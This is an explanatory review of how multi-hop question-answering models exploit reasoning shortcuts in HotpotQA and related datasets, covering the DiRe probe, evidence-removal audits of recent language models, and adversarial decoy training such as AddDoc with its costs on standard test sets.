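# Training-data fixes for shortcut reasoning in multi-hop question answering, and what they cost on standard test sets

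## Multi-hop questions and the shortcuts that answer them

In multi-hop question answering, a model answers a question by combining facts from two or more passages of text. Each step, called a hop, finds a fact needed for the next step or for the answer. For example, to answer "When was the singer of Radiohead born?", a reader has to find out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth. Researchers collect such questions to train models and to test whether a model can reason across documents or only find a sentence that resembles the question.

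Many questions written to require two hops also contain a reasoning shortcut, a cue that leads to the right answer while skipping at least one hop. A model trained on such questions can learn to use the cue instead of the reasoning. Since 2019 researchers have tried to prevent this, mostly by changing the training data. The resulting models tend to do better on tests where the shortcut no longer works, while their scores on the standard test sets have risen in some cases and fallen in others.

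### HotpotQA

Much of this work uses HotpotQA, a collection of 112,779 questions about Wikipedia that Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write. For most questions, the researchers took two articles, one of which links to the other in its opening paragraph. They showed a worker both opening paragraphs and asked for a question that needs information from both. The worker also marked the sentences that lead to the answer, which are called supporting facts.

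The questions come in two types. A bridge question depends on an entity it does not name, such as Thom Yorke above, which the reader needs to get from one paragraph to the other. A comparison question compares two similar things, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant has played for more NBA teams. Comparison questions make up about a fifth of the public development set.

In HotpotQA's distractor setting, a model receives the question and ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the supporting paragraphs that the worker saw. The other eight are distractors, which a program retrieved from Wikipedia by using the question as a search query and ranking paragraphs with tf-idf, a method that favours text sharing rare words with the query. HotpotQA also has a full-wiki setting, where the model must search all of Wikipedia. Work on shortcuts mostly uses the distractor setting, because a wrong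 answer there cannot result from a search that missed the right page.

The two standard scores, exact match (EM) and F1, come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), an earlier question answering dataset. EM is the share of answers identical to the reference, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer), averaged over all questions. If the reference is "World's Best Goalkeeper" and the model answers "Best Goalkeeper", EM is 0, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. Papers usually multiply both scores by 100. Yang and colleagues' baseline model scored 44.44 EM and 58.28 F1 on the development set.

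### Two routes to one answer

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, work through a question from that development set. It asks what the IFFHS, a federation of football historians and statisticians, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The intended route has two hops, first to a supporting paragraph that names the father as Peter Schmeichel, then to the paragraph on Peter Schmeichel, which says he was voted World's Best Goalkeeper.

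A model can ignore Kasper and still answer correctly. The question contains "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", and no distractor mentions a 1992 IFFHS vote about anyone else, so the model only needs to find the sentence that matches those words. EM and F1 don't depend on how the model found the answer.

Jiang and Bansal read 50 randomly chosen bridge questions from the development set and found this kind of shortcut in 26. I take this as a sign that the problem is widespread, but not as a measure of its size, because the sample is small (the 95% interval is roughly 38% to 66%) and the count covers only this one pattern.

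 Comparison questions rarely have it, since Wikipedia seldom states outright that one person is a year older than another.

Part of the cause is that the question writers never saw the distractors, which the program fetched afterwards. A writer could make sure that a question drew on both paragraphs, but not that it would still need both once eight others were added. The Schmeichel question would need two hops only if some distractor reported another IFFHS vote from 1992, and a search by word overlap does not reliably find one.

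The wording adds to the problem, because the last sub-question, what somebody was "voted to be by the IFFHS in 1992", is so specific that it nearly identifies the sentence containing the answer on its own. Jiang and Bansal advise question writers to keep this part vague. Their example of a better question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The phrase "government position" gives a keyword search little to match.

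*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) uses the same question as an example of one with a shortcut. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs supplied with the question held a government position, so a reader can find the answer without knowing anything about the film. The cue is the type of the answer, and vaguer wording does not remove it.

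Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account. They judged that 27 need two hops. In 35, the distractors were too weak to make the second hop necessary, mostly because only one paragraph contained a possible answer of the right type. Another 26 included a condition that a reader can ignore. One of these asks for the industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, who founded Kaiser Ventures, but the company had only one founder, so the description isn't needed to identify him. Eight were plain one-hop questions, and four had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

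Yang and colleagues estimated that only about 6% of their questions were answerable from one paragraph. Their sample included comparison questions, which accounts for some of the gap, but they also seem to have applied a looser standard. They list a question asking which former Pittsburgh Pirate was nicknamed "The Cobra" as one that requires checking several properties, although the nickname alone identifies Dave Parker. Better distractors could turn the 35 weak-distractor questions into real two-hop questions, but the 34 with an unnecessary condition or a single hop would stay easy in any context.

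### Models that cannot make two hops

Because hand counts depend on who does the judging, Min and colleagues also built a model that cannot connect paragraphs. It uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The model processes the question with one paragraph at a time, so nothing in Kasper Schmeichel's paragraph can affect how it processes Peter's. For each of the ten paragraphs, it produces a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then keeps the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

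This model scored 67.08 F1 on the development set, almost nine points above Yang and colleagues' baseline, which read all ten paragraphs together. BERT is a much stronger model than that baseline, so a fairer comparison is with the public leaderboard of March 2019. The top leaderboard system in Min and colleagues' comparison, also built on BERT, scored 69.76 on the hidden test set. The two sets of questions differ, but a gap of under three points suggests that the ability to connect paragraphs was adding little.

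The single-paragraph model's average score combines different results for two question types. On comparison questions that need both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, it scored 54.46 F1, which is close to guessing between two names. Its success comes from bridge questions, and much of that success seems to depend on answer type. When Min and colleagues cut every question to five tokens, starting at the question word, F1 fell only to 52.13. The Corliss Archer question, for example, became "What government position was held".

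People can also answer many bridge questions with one supporting paragraph missing. Graduate students in the field scored 87.37 F1 on 200 bridge questions when they had all ten paragraphs. Another group, who did not have the supporting paragraph that lacks the answer, scored 82.06. A longer context does not remove the problem by itself. The single-paragraph model still scored 53.12 when it was given 500 paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia plus the two supporting ones.

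Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted their models further, to one sentence at a time, and gave them the easier task of picking a sentence that contains the answer. On HotpotQA's development questions, a simple model succeeded 45.4% of the time and a model that aligns the words of the question and sentence more closely succeeded 57.2% of the time, compared with 5.4% for a random pick. These percentages measure sentences found, so they are not directly comparable with Min and colleagues' F1. Chen and Durrett add that the results may overstate what a one-hop model can do, because some sentences contain several plausible answers. On SQuAD, where few questions need more than one sentence, the same two models reached 70.0% and 88.0%. HotpotQA is therefore harder than SQuAD for a model confined to single sentences, but not nearly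 as hard as its design intended.

One of Chen and Durrett's examples shows the keyword match again. The question asks which city has the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. The intended chain runs from the family to the Oberoi Group to Delhi, but the sentence that contains "Delhi" also contains "hotel company" and "head office". They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, with nine random entities from the paragraphs as wrong options. A model given only the question and the options chose correctly 68.01% of the time, compared with 70.01% for a model that was also given the paragraphs. Random options are easy to rule out, so the ordinary version of HotpotQA is less vulnerable to this shortcut, but the result shows that the form of a question can reveal a lot about its answer.

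### Permitting a shortcut and using one

These experiments show that HotpotQA permits shortcuts, but not whether a given model uses them. Single-paragraph BERT could only use shortcuts, whereas a model given all ten paragraphs might make both hops on the Schmeichel question and reach the same answer. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) distinguishes whether models can cheat from how much current models do, and estimates the latter with its DiRe probe. Testing whether a model relies on a shortcut requires changing the context, either by removing a fact that the intended route needs or by adding text that makes the shortcut fail, and then checking whether the answer changes.

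Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, removed facts from 300 HotpotQA questions and tested three large language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The models averaged 81.2% correct with the full context and 69.7% with one piece of supporting evidence removed. Deleting a similar amount of background text left the average almost unchanged, at 81.5%. When a model had answered a question correctly, removing a piece of evidence prevented the right answer only 16.6% of the time. Cues in the remaining text may not explain all of this, because a model may have learned a fact such as Peter Schmeichel's award during training. Deleting a paragraph does not show whether the model relied on memory or a keyword match.

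### Why the standard test does not catch it

Ordinary training does not favor the intended route over a shortcut that works equally well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the layout changed. Position and shape were equally good rules for pictures with the training layout, so it was impossible to tell from the score on those pictures which rule the network had learned.

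The same reasoning applies to HotpotQA, whose held-out questions come from the same collection procedure and distractor search as its training questions. A keyword match that works in training will therefore often work in the test. A model that matches keywords gets the same credit for the Schmeichel question as one that makes both hops, and it may even score higher on questions where the intended hops are difficult.

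Held-out questions of this kind form the original test set, which for HotpotQA is usually the development set. Exposing the shortcut requires a challenge set, which *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) defines as test data that focuses on one especially hard part of a task, such as answering without a well-known shortcut. A successful fix should raise the score on the challenge set. Its effect on the original test set is harder to predict, because a model that stops using a shortcut also loses the points it gained that way. The original-set cost is the amount by which the model's score on the original test set falls below that of the same model with normal training.

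HotpotQA fits this scheme imperfectly. Before splitting the data, Yang and colleagues set aside 18,089 mostly single-hop questions and 56,814 that a 2018 model answered correctly with high confidence, to use only for training. The development and test sets therefore contain only harder questions, and probably fewer of the shortcuts that model could use. Jiang and Bansal's 26 out of 50 come from these harder questions.

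Researchers have tried four kinds of fix: adding decoy documents so that the shortcut also points to a wrong answer, training on contexts with some evidence missing, filtering or rebalancing the questions so that fewer are easy (as in the 2022 dataset MuSiQue), and changing the training objective so that a model gains less from a shortcut.

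## Measuring how much of a score comes from disconnected reasoning

A model that reads all ten HotpotQA paragraphs at once may make both hops on one question and match keywords on the next. To find out whether a fix has changed how the model answers, researchers need to separate the part of its score that depends on connecting facts from the rest. Trivedi and colleagues designed the DiRe probe to do this for any model, on any dataset that marks its supporting facts.

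### The DiRe condition

In one example from Trivedi and colleagues, the question is which country gained independence when the Cold War started. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other dates India's independence to the same year. A reader who connects the facts uses the year from the first to find the second. A model can skip this step if only one fact in the context gives a date for a country's independence. It can even identify both supporting facts correctly, because the one about the Cold War is just as easy to find on its own. They call it disconnected reasoning when a model handles parts of the evidence separately and never uses one part to select or interpret another.

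The test for disconnected reasoning (DiRe) checks whether a model can reach the right output without connecting the supporting facts. This avoids having to define good reasoning, which depends on what the facts mean. The test splits the supporting facts into two groups and runs the model twice, each time with one group missing from the context, so the model cannot connect the two groups. It then combines the two outputs without any reasoning. For answers, it keeps the one in which the model was more confident. For supporting facts, it takes everything the model picked in either run. If the combined output is right, the model meets the DiRe condition on that question.

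For the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father, a keyword-matching model without Kasper's paragraph still finds the 1992 IFFHS vote and answers "World's Best Goalkeeper" with high confidence. Without Peter's paragraph, it has no good candidate and gives some other answer with low confidence. The more confident answer is correct, so the model meets the condition.

There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split n facts into two groups, which gives one split for two facts, three for three and seven for four. The probe tries every split and keeps the model's best result, because a model may connect two facts out of three and find the third by a shortcut. It would then fail on any split that separates the two connected facts, so the shortcut is detected only by the split that keeps them together.

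### From the condition to a score

For each question, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of the model's original F1 and its F1 on the probe. They treat the average of these lower scores as the part of the original score that disconnected reasoning can explain, and attribute the rest to multi-fact reasoning. Subtracting the probe's average F1 from the original average would be misleading, because a model sometimes succeeds on the probe with a question it gets wrong in its original form, and those successes cannot explain any of its original score.

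Three invented questions show how this works:

- "When did the bridge that Anna Holt's father designed open?" The context describes only one bridge, so the model gives the right year whether or not it sees the paragraph about her father.
- "What instrument did the founder of the Marlow Quartet play?" The context describes four musicians. The model answers correctly in full, but without the paragraph that names the founder it picks the wrong musician.
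- "In which city did the sister of the painter Ivo Brandt die?" The reference is "Lisbon", but Brandt himself died in Porto, and the model answers "Porto and Lisbon". One word in three is right, which gives an F1 of 50. Without Brandt's paragraph the model just answers "Lisbon".

| Question | Original F1 | Probe F1 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Instrument | 100 | 0 | 0 |
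| City | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Average | 83.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The model's DiRe score is 50.0, which leaves 33.3 points for multi-fact reasoning, all of them from the instrument question. Subtracting the averages would have left only 16.7 points.

Researchers can use the probe to judge either a model or a dataset. To judge a model, they train it in the normal way, run it on the probe and calculate the score as above. Normal training doesn't include contexts with missing facts, so Trivedi and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model briefly on 1% or 5% of the probe data to get it used to the format. To judge a dataset, they train a strong model fully on the probe data, so that it learns whatever disconnected cues the questions contain, and report its probe score directly. That score estimates how much a model could use disconnected reasoning on the dataset if training rewarded it, which may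 be more than a normally trained model does.

### What XLNet's score consisted of

Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to XLNet-Base, a 2019 language model that can read all ten HotpotQA paragraphs at once, and to their own version of Yang and colleagues' baseline, a much simpler recurrent network. XLNet scored 71.9 answer F1 and the recurrent network 60.2. Multi-fact reasoning accounted for only 17.5 of XLNet's points and about as many of the recurrent network's, so by this measure nearly all of the 11.7-point improvement came from better disconnected reasoning. On a stricter score that also requires the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet led by 14 points, but only 3 of those points came from multi-fact reasoning. Fine-tuning on some of the probe data changed these estimates only slightly.

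Asking a model to name its evidence is weak protection against disconnected reasoning. XLNet trained on the probe data reached 91.2 F1 at finding the supporting paragraphs and 75.7 at finding the supporting sentences, even though half of the evidence was always missing. The same procedure gave HotpotQA a DiRe score of 59.8 for answers.

A sanity check used a version of XLNet trained to read one paragraph at a time. This model cannot connect paragraphs, so its whole score should count as disconnected, and almost all of it did. It scored 67.4 F1 on the original questions and nearly the same on the probe. This result is close to guaranteed, because the two reduced contexts together include every paragraph, so the model's most confident answer across both is the one it would have chosen from all ten paragraphs. The check shows that the probe detects disconnected reasoning when a model can do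 nothing else, but not that the probe gives a model credit for the connections it does make.

The probe may underestimate multi-fact reasoning. A model might make both hops when it has the full context and fall back on keywords only when a paragraph is missing, but the probe would still count its answer as disconnected. The probe also counts lucky guesses as disconnected reasoning, and on a comparison question with two possible answers, the more confident of two guesses will often be right. The 17.5 points are therefore better read as a low estimate of XLNet's multi-fact reasoning. The comparison with the recurrent network is probably more reliable, although a stronger model may also be better at falling back on keywords.

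Trivedi and colleagues point out another problem with their probe, that a model may already know the missing fact. If it learned during training that Peter Schmeichel is Kasper's father, it can find the award in Peter's paragraph without needing Kasper's. It has made both hops, one from memory, but the probe counts the answer as disconnected. The researchers expect this to matter less for their fix, which trains models to recognize incomplete contexts.

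With large language models, it is harder to rule out that the model answered from remembered facts. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, with the bridging paragraph missing. It scored 44.2 F1 on 5,000 such questions, compared with 68.7 on 4,174 original ones. The researchers conclude that language models exploit HotpotQA's shortcuts even without training on the dataset, but remembered facts would explain the result equally well. The test is also looser than the original probe because it compares averages from samples of different sizes instead of matching scores question by question.

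The same paper includes a test that keeps the context unchanged and asks the two steps of each question separately. Llama-2-13B answered about 52% of 1,000 HotpotQA questions correctly, but it got at least one step wrong for a fifth of those. For earlier models trained on HotpotQA, the share was close to half. This test gives a lower estimate of shortcut use because it cannot detect a model that can do both steps but takes the shortcut anyway.

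### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

In *REALHOP*, Tao and colleagues measure how often a model needs the evidence for each hop. For each question that the model answers correctly with the full context, they remove the evidence for one hop at a time and record the share of removals that prevent the right answer. The Behavioral Necessity Rate is the average of this share over all these questions. A two-hop question counts as 100% if both removals prevent the right answer and as 50% if only one does.

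Removing text could also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as broken paragraphs. Deleting a similar amount of background text controls for this, and the result is not counted in the rate.

The earlier HotpotQA results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max come from a wider audit. It also tested the models on two other standard datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue (built to resist shortcuts), and on two adversarial sets, which add paragraphs that form a complete but false chain of reasoning. Bhuiya and colleagues made one of these sets, Plausible Distractors, by changing a detail in one step of a HotpotQA question and having GPT-4 write two paragraphs to match. For a question about the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway, the true chain leads through *Spy Hunter* to the remake's creator, Adam Dawes, while the false chain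 leads through *Road Blaster*, an Atari game, to a made-up creator called Jonathan Fields. The other set, FalseCoTQA, adds false chains to MuSiQue questions.

The figures below are percentages, averaged over the three models.

| Question set | Correct with full context | Correct with background removed | Correct with one hop's evidence removed | Behavioral Necessity Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
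| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| Plausible Distractors | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

The models' rates hardly differed on HotpotQA, ranging from 15.6% to 17.2%. Even with false chains in the context, the answer was still correct after more than half of the removals.

These rates are not on the same scale as DiRe scores. A keyword matcher with no memory would get 50% on the Schmeichel question, because removing Kasper's paragraph changes nothing while removing Peter's takes away the answer. The same behavior would count as entirely disconnected under the DiRe probe. On the MuSiQue sample, which contains questions with two, three and four hops, a model that used only the last paragraph of each chain would get about 41%.

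All three standard datasets fall below these levels, so keyword matching cannot be the whole explanation. HotpotQA has two removals per question, so an average of 16.6% means that even the more damaging removal prevented the right answer at most a third of the time. On a bridge question, the more damaging removal should usually be the one that takes out the sentence with the answer. The models often answered correctly after the main evidence was removed.

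### What a low rate shows

Some of the evidence may have remained in the context. On HotpotQA, Tao and colleagues removed only the annotated supporting sentences and left the rest of the paragraph, which may repeat or hint at the answer. Distractors can also contain the missing fact. Trivedi and colleagues had crowd workers check one random distractor for each of 115 questions, and in two cases it could replace a supporting paragraph. At that rate, about one question in eight would have a replacement among its eight distractors, too few to account for most of the surviving answers.

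Memory probably accounts for more. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models the questions without context. GPT-4o exactly matched the reference answer on 41% of HotpotQA questions, 35% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 27% of MuSiQue questions. DeepSeek-V3 did so on 39%, 33% and 17%. The datasets that models answered more often without context also had lower necessity rates in the audit. Some of these answers will have been guesses, since many comparison questions have only two plausible answers.

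Newer models can answer more questions from memory. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 25.0 EM on MuSiQue without any documents, compared with 13.1 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-5 did have documents to search, it often supplied a connecting entity that the search had not found. Trivedi and colleagues warned about this situation, in which a model takes one hop from memory and the other from the text. Such a model does not need to have memorized the final answer, so tests without any context understate how much memory can help when a single fact is missing from the text.

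Smaller models seem to depend more on the text. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) gave four open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters the contexts that MuSiQue officially marks as unanswerable. When a model had answered a question correctly with the normal context and still gave a usable answer with the unanswerable one, that answer was correct 18.3% to 22.4% of the time. In the audit by Tao and colleagues, models still answered correctly after about 73% of removals on MuSiQue. The two studies removed evidence differently, so size and memory may not explain the whole gap, but its direction is what one would expect if large models were filling in missing facts.

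A model that answers from memory can do so by reasoning or by a shortcut. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, describes research that looked for the connecting entity in a model's internal activity. The entity appeared when the model was combining two remembered facts, but not when it had learned a direct association between the subject of the question and the answer. Accuracy fell by almost a factor of three when researchers removed the questions or cues that allowed such direct associations. Deleting text from the context cannot distinguish these cases, because the model can still produce the answer in both.

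A model can react to missing evidence even when its answer stays the same. Lei and Liu deleted a supporting sentence from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA contexts and, separately, an equally long sentence from the same paragraph that was not needed. They then compared the scores that the model gave to every possible first word, or piece of a word, of its answer. Among pairs where neither deletion changed the answer, deleting the supporting sentence changed the pattern of scores more in 82.7% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This does not show whether the models had used the supporting sentence to connect two facts.

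A low necessity rate therefore shows that correct answers do not require the annotated steps, which is good evidence that the dataset is a poor test of multi-hop reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that the model used a shortcut, since the model may have several ways to reach the answer and may have used the intended one when the text allowed it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate does not show whether a model used a given hop internally.

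### Questions that memory cannot answer

Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions around invented people and things so that models could not answer from memory. They also split some facts into two statements that a reader has to combine, and added competing paths that lead to wrong answers. In their example, the question is about a manuscript by Evan Hale's son, displayed at Harbor Museum, but the context also mentions one by his nephew, displayed at West Museum. A model that only looks for a manuscript in a museum finds two candidates and needs the family relationship to choose between them.

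The average necessity rate rose from 27.4% on the original questions to 94.4% on the rebuilt ones. The models answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. The increase was about the same among questions that a model got right in both versions, so it does not come from a change in which questions qualified. Deleting background text left around nine in ten correct answers intact. On 81 questions from FRAMES, another set based on Wikipedia, a similar reconstruction raised the rate from 6.6–8.1% to about 89%.

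They also added the changes in stages on 73 of the MuSiQue questions. New names and rewritten facts alone raised the rate from 23.3% to 57.9%, while accuracy with the full context fell only from 94.9% to 93.0%. This suggests that many of the surviving answers had come from memory, although the divided facts may have contributed too. Adding the competing paths raised the rate to 91.3% and lowered accuracy to 82.8%.

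Part of the last increase in the rate may reflect how the model behaves after the true evidence is removed, rather than how it answered before. A competing path offers the model a specific wrong answer, which becomes more attractive once that evidence is missing. The model may then choose the wrong answer when it could otherwise have guessed the right one or worked it out from the remaining text. The same applies to Plausible Distractors and FalseCoTQA, where the false chains stayed in the context throughout.

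Accuracy with the full context does not have this problem, and on this measure the competing paths separated older models from newer ones. Six earlier models, including GPT-4o, averaged 58.8% on the 73 questions with new names and rewritten facts, but 19.5% with competing paths added. The three current models stayed at 82.8%. On the full set of 790 questions, about two-thirds of the current models' mistakes were the wrong answers at the end of a competing path, which shows that they too sometimes follow a plausible chain without checking every relation. But they usually chose the right path among unfamiliar names, which seems hard to do without connecting the facts.

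## Adding decoy documents to the training data

Tao and colleagues' rebuilt questions contain competing paths, so a shortcut leads to two answers at test time. Researchers can add similar text to the training data. A model that matches keywords will then often be wrong during training too, which should push it to answer some other way. It could learn to connect the facts, but it could also learn what the decoys look like. Researchers first ran into this problem with SQuAD, where each question comes with a single paragraph.

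### Decoy sentences in single-passage questions

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph. For example, one question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer as John Elway. BiDAF, a widely used model at the time, answered correctly at first but changed its answer to Jeff Dean after they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

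A program generated the decoy sentences by changing names, numbers and adjectives in the question, choosing a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, and combining the two into a statement. Crowd workers then fixed the grammar. With these sentences added, the average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on the original data plus a decoy version of each example. Its F1 on the decoy test doubled from 34.8 to 70.4, while its F1 on the original questions fell from 75.8 to 75.1. But when they moved the test decoys to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers (Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean, for example), the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the model trained without decoys. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of each paragraph and to reject the fake answers used in training.

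Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both cues by putting the decoy at a random place in the paragraph and drawing each fake answer from all SQuAD training answers of the same type. Decoy examples made up 20% of the training data. The table gives F1 for a stronger version of BiDAF.

| Training data | Original questions | Decoy last | Decoy first | Decoy first, different fake answers |
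|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 41.96 |
| With decoys always last | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 46.85 |
| With varied decoys | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 77.06 |

Varying the decoys' position during training mattered more than varying their fake answers. A model trained only with decoys at the end lost more than 27 points when tested with decoys at the start. A model trained with decoys in random positions, but with fake answers from a fixed list, lost less than four points when tested with a different list.

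Training on varied decoys lowered this model's score on the original questions by 1.16 points. The drop was only 0.13 points when Wang and Bansal also marked, for each word in the question and paragraph, whether the other text contained a synonym or antonym of it. For a model trained without decoys, adding this information raised F1 on the decoy test only from 42.45 to 44.60. A model can usually answer ordinary SQuAD questions correctly even if it overlooks antonyms, so training on those questions alone did little to teach it to use the information.

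### How AddDoc builds a decoy

A decoy for a two-hop question has to match the part of the question that the shortcut uses but not the part it ignores. Jiang and Bansal's AddDoc method makes such decoys by copying the paragraph that contains the answer and changing the copy.

One example question asks for the headquarters of the company where Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. According to the first supporting paragraph, Warrier is a singer and composer who used to work for Tata Consultancy Services. The second places the company's headquarters in Mumbai. None of the distractor paragraphs mentions a headquarters, so a model can find Mumbai by looking for that word.

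AddDoc first generates a fake answer. To replace "Mumbai", it takes the ten closest words in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie near each other, and picks one that is not spelled too much like the original, in this case "Delhi". If none of the ten qualifies, it uses a random answer from another HotpotQA question. In a longer answer it changes only one word, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender".

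With only this change, the copy would place the headquarters of Tata Consultancy Services in Delhi, and the chain from Warrier would lead to two answers. AddDoc therefore also replaces the bridge entity, the company's name, with the title of a random Wikipedia article. Here the title is "Valencia Street Circuit", so the decoy describes Valencia Street Circuit Limited, an Indian IT company headquartered in Delhi. The keyword now leads to both cities, and the reader needs Warrier's paragraph to know which company the question means.

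The program relies on the bridge entity being the title of one of the two supporting paragraphs, which is true of most examples, instead of identifying it from the text. It replaces the copied paragraph's title throughout the copy, and also replaces the other supporting paragraph's title if it appears there.

The random titles could become a new cue. "Tata Consultancy Services" appears in Warrier's paragraph as well as its own, but "Valencia Street Circuit" would appear only in the decoy. A model could learn to skip any paragraph whose title occurs nowhere else. For each decoy, AddDoc therefore adds a real document that contains the decoy's title. Jiang and Bansal found that models trained without these extra documents did equally well on a test that included them. Those models had evidently not relied on the title cue, but the researchers kept the documents in case later models did.

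The main challenge set has four decoys per question, placed at random among the other paragraphs. Every added document replaces an original distractor, so the context still has ten paragraphs. Four decoys and their four title documents would take up all eight distractor places. Comparison questions are unchanged because they rarely contain this kind of shortcut.

### The training mix and its results

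Jiang and Bansal made decoy versions of the training examples and added a random 40% of them to the regular training set. HotpotQA's distractor setting has 90,447 training questions, so if every question has a decoy version, this adds roughly 36,000 examples and leaves about 70% of the mix regular. The fake titles and answers came from the training set, while those in the challenge set came from the development set, so memorizing particular fakes would not help much on the challenge set.

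They trained two versions each of a one-hop and a two-hop model. The one-hop model is Yang and colleagues' baseline. The two-hop model processes the question in two steps, using a component that selects which words to focus on in each, and it also learns to point to the bridge entity after the first step. The second version of each model also learns to mark the supporting sentences (supporting-fact supervision). The scores are EM, because a fake answer such as "World's Best Defender" shares words with the right one and would earn partial credit under F1.

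| Model | Regular training, original test | Regular training, decoy test | Decoy training, original test | Decoy training, decoy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| One-hop with supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop with supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

Training on decoys raised all four models' scores on the decoy test by 6 to 14.6 points. On the original test, the two models without supporting-fact supervision (training to mark the supporting sentences) lost 0.77 and 1.97 points, while the two with it gained 2.00 and 0.67. The survey *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022) reports that training with these decoys also improves performance on the original test, but this holds only for the models with supporting-fact supervision.

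Each loss is small enough that it could be chance on its own, but Jiang and Bansal also tested two reduced versions of the two-hop model, both without supporting-fact supervision. After training with decoys, EM on the original test fell from 46.12 to 45.20 in the version without the component that focuses on parts of the question, and from 43.31 to 41.90 in the version without the bridge-entity task. All four models trained without supporting-fact supervision lost between 0.8 and 2 points. They share much of their design, so they are not four independent tests, but a small real drop seems more likely than chance in all four.

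In a later paper, *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) built a network out of small modules, each with one job, such as finding an entity, moving from one entity to the next or comparing two. The network combines these modules according to the question. It learned from answers and bridge entities, and the paper doesn't mention training on supporting sentences. Training with decoys also raised this model's EM on the decoy test, from 44.70 to 49.25, and lowered its EM on the original test, from 50.13 to 49.33.

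This network handled decoys well even with regular training, scoring 44.70, which the supervised one-hop model reached only after training with decoys. A design suited to two hops can therefore provide some of the same protection as the altered data. After training with decoys, the network and the two models with supporting-fact supervision did almost equally well on the tests with and without decoys. The ordinary one-hop and two-hop models still scored four to five points lower when decoys were present.

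### Checks on the decoys

Jiang and Bansal repeated the tests that had revealed a weakness in the SQuAD models. Putting all the decoys at the beginning of the context changed the retrained models' scores by no more than about 0.3 points, so training with decoys in random positions had avoided the problem that Jia and Liang found. Doubling the number of decoys to eight had a larger effect.

| Model after decoy training | Four decoys, random places | Four decoys first | Eight decoys, random places | Eight decoys first |
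|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 37.65 | 37.72 | 34.14 | 34.84 |
| One-hop with supporting facts | 44.65 | 44.51 | 43.42 | 43.59 |
| Two-hop | 40.72 | 41.03 | 37.26 | 37.70 |
| Two-hop with supporting facts | 46.87 | 47.14 | 44.28 | 44.44 |

More decoys mean more chances to pick a wrong answer, so the drops suggest that the retrained models were still partly guessing among similar paragraphs. Their errors also suggest this. Jiang and Bansal looked at questions that the one-hop model answered correctly in the original context but incorrectly with decoys. Training with decoys made these errors less common, but the share of them that included text from a decoy only fell from 96.3% to 95.4%.

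Some errors could also come from faulty decoys. If a decoy was still linked to the first supporting paragraph by an entity other than a title, its fake answer would be as valid as the real one. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 examples by hand and found no such case. With a sample that small, a few percent of examples could still have faulty decoys, but that would be too few to explain the drops.

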